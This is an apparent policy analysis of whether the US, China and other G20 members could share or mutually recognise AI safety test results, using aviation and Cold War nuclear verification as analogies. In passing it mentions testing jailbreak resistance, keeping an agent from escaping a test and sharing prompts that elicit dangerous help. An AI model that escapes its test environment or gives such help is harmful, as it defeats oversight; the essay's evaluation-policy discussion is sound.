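Britain's larger project is the proposed Manchester Compact, which would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for incident reporting and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Ministers want international agreement on safeguards before they introduce a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the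 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

The compact is still a proposal and binds nobody. "Independent safety checks" could mean checks by another government, a private firm or a separate team in the same country. The G20 works by consensus, so Britain would need both Washington and Beijing to accept the wording, a little over a year after both accepted the sentence on sovereignty. A promise to rely on foreign tests is very unlikely to win both governments' approval. Britain might instead get G20 members to promise to read another member's test report before demanding a test of their own. Every government would keep its power to refuse a model, and developers could avoid some repeated work.

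### Could the United States and China accept each other's results?

The United States and China already do something similar in aviation. Since 2017, an agreement has let each country's regulator rely on parts of the other's work when approving aircraft. Both countries also take part in ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, so each has accepted outside reviews of how it governs an industry. But China is outside the OECD system for sharing chemical safety data and the arrangement for recognizing IT security certificates. The IT security arrangement is closer to what a frontier AI test would involve.

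The two governments also disagree about where standards should come from. At Chapel Hill, China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, backed the United Nations as the main channel for setting AI standards, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026). Most countries have an equal vote in UN bodies, which gives Washington a reason to prefer the network of testing institutes, which includes US allies but not China. A standard that both governments used would probably have to come from experts first.

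For open-weight models, the two governments would only need to exchange testing methods. Neither needs to accept the other's results, because each can download the weights and run the tests again. If Chinese testers reported that Kimi K3 refused 95% of dangerous requests, CAISI could repeat the test in a few days, provided it had the questions and settings.

Sharing the testing is harder for closed models. American officials reading a Chinese report on an unreleased Chinese model would have to trust that the testers had tried hard, that the developer had given them the real model and that Beijing had not edited the findings. They could check none of this, and Chinese officials would be in the same position with an American report. Each government would also suspect that the other might hide an ability it could use as a weapon. Recognition of tests for hacking or weapons abilities therefore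 does not seem feasible for now. Cryptography or special hardware might one day let a tester prove which model it had tested without revealing the weights, but that would not prove that the questions were hard enough.

In a more modest example from the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on ways to measure each other's nuclear tests, though they never agreed to trust each other's reports. For years American officials suspected that Soviet tests broke an agreed limit of 150 kilotons, partly because scientists disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's size from distant seismic signals. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and in 1990 both ratified the treaty containing the limit.

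American and Chinese testers could similarly give the same 200 tasks to an open-weight model that both already have, compare results and work out why any scores differed. They should start with methods for testing whether a model resists jailbreaks, or for keeping an agent from escaping a test, because improving these mostly helps defenders. Neither side would share its best methods for getting a model to break into computers, since those are close to being weapons.

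Governments could start sharing warnings even sooner, at least about dangers in their own countries' models. A Chinese warning about an American model would be easier to dismiss as an attack on a competitor, but it could include the prompt that produced the dangerous response. If Chinese testers found a way to make Claude give dangerous help, Anthropic could check within minutes by running their prompt.

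Other countries don't have to wait for the United States and China to trust each other. Kenya could rely on CAISI for tests of American models and ask Singapore or Britain to test Chinese ones, or it could compare the American and Chinese governments' reports on the same open-weight model and look into the differences. A closed Chinese model would be harder to assess, because Western testers would have only a customer's access and few countries have reason to trust what Beijing reports about the rest.
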